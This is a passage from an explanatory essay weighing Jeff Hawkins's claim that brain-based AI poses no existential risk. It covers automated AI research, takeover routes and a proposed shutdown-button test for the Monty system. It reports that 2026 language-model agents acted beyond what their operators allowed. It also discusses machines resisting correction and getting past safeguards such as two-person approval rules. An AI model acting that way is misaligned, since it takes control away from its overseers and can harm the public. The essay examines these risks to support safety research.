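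AI research is the most important case because it is done largely on computers. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

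Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI did 26% of the work instantly (*p* = 0.26), the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The remaining work includes deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish, which is roughly the kind of bottleneck Hawkins has in mind.

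The evidence so far favours Hawkins on the intelligence explosion but not on the broader point. Progress is limited mostly by computing power and human attention, and human attention becomes less of a limit as machines take over more of the work. If machines did 90 per cent of it, the same formula would allow a ten-fold speed-up. These figures come from companies that build deep networks, so they show what a laboratory could do with AI assistants, not how fast a cortical system would learn.

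A catastrophe would not require an intelligence explosion. Machines could improve over decades while people handed them more and more of the economy, and a flaw in their goals might do little harm until they controlled enough to resist correction. In a 2019 podcast interview, Hawkins said he thought machines with human-like intelligence were possible in less than 20 years. If so, there may be limited time to work out what their goals should be, although his estimates tend to be too early. In 2014 he expected to finish reverse engineering the neocortex within five years.

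### Could people always stop it?

Hawkins says a machine could defy everyone only if it controlled most of the world's communications, production and transport, or if somebody let it make a threat as serious as nuclear war. He notes that societies already guard against people who might try this. No one controls the whole internet, and it takes more than one person to launch a nuclear missile.

These safeguards make a sudden seizure of power harder. They help less if people voluntarily hand over control because the machine can run a port or a power grid more cheaply than they can. The safeguards also depend on different operators acting independently. A rule requiring two people to approve a launch offers little protection if both get their information from copies of the same program.

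Hawkins himself regards self-replicating things as dangerous, and a machine that could design a virus and persuade someone to make it could do enormous harm without running the world's factories. It is uncertain whether any machine will be able to do that, but Hawkins's sixth premise considers only one route to disaster.

### Which conclusion survives?

In 2026, agents built on language models acted outside what their operators had allowed, although nobody had given them a drive to survive. This is evidence against the idea that a machine without an animal's drives will stay within bounds. It is weak evidence about cortical systems, because language models learn from human writing and then from rewards for completing tasks, and a system like Monty might learn neither way. A cortical system trained with such rewards would have more in common with language models.

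Hawkins's argument supports the modest conclusion that a machine with only the neocortex's ability to model the world, and no way to choose actions beyond answering questions or moving a sensor, would have no obvious reason to harm anyone. It is also reasonable to reject the assumption that intelligence alone brings ambition, greed or a fear of death.

Hawkins's argument does not establish that brain-based AI would pose no existential risk. That conclusion is about complete machines, which include a part that sets goals. Hawkins leaves that part to designers, and the Thousand Brains Project has not yet built it. The size of the risk is unknown, and it may turn out to be small if researchers find a reliable way to make such machines accept correction.

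The project could start testing this while its systems are still weak. Once Monty can push objects around in a simulator, its programmers could train it with rewards to move a cup to a shelf, add a button that cancels the task, and see whether it learns to keep the button out of reach. If it did, they could try to find a design that leaves the button alone and check whether it still does so as Monty's models improve.
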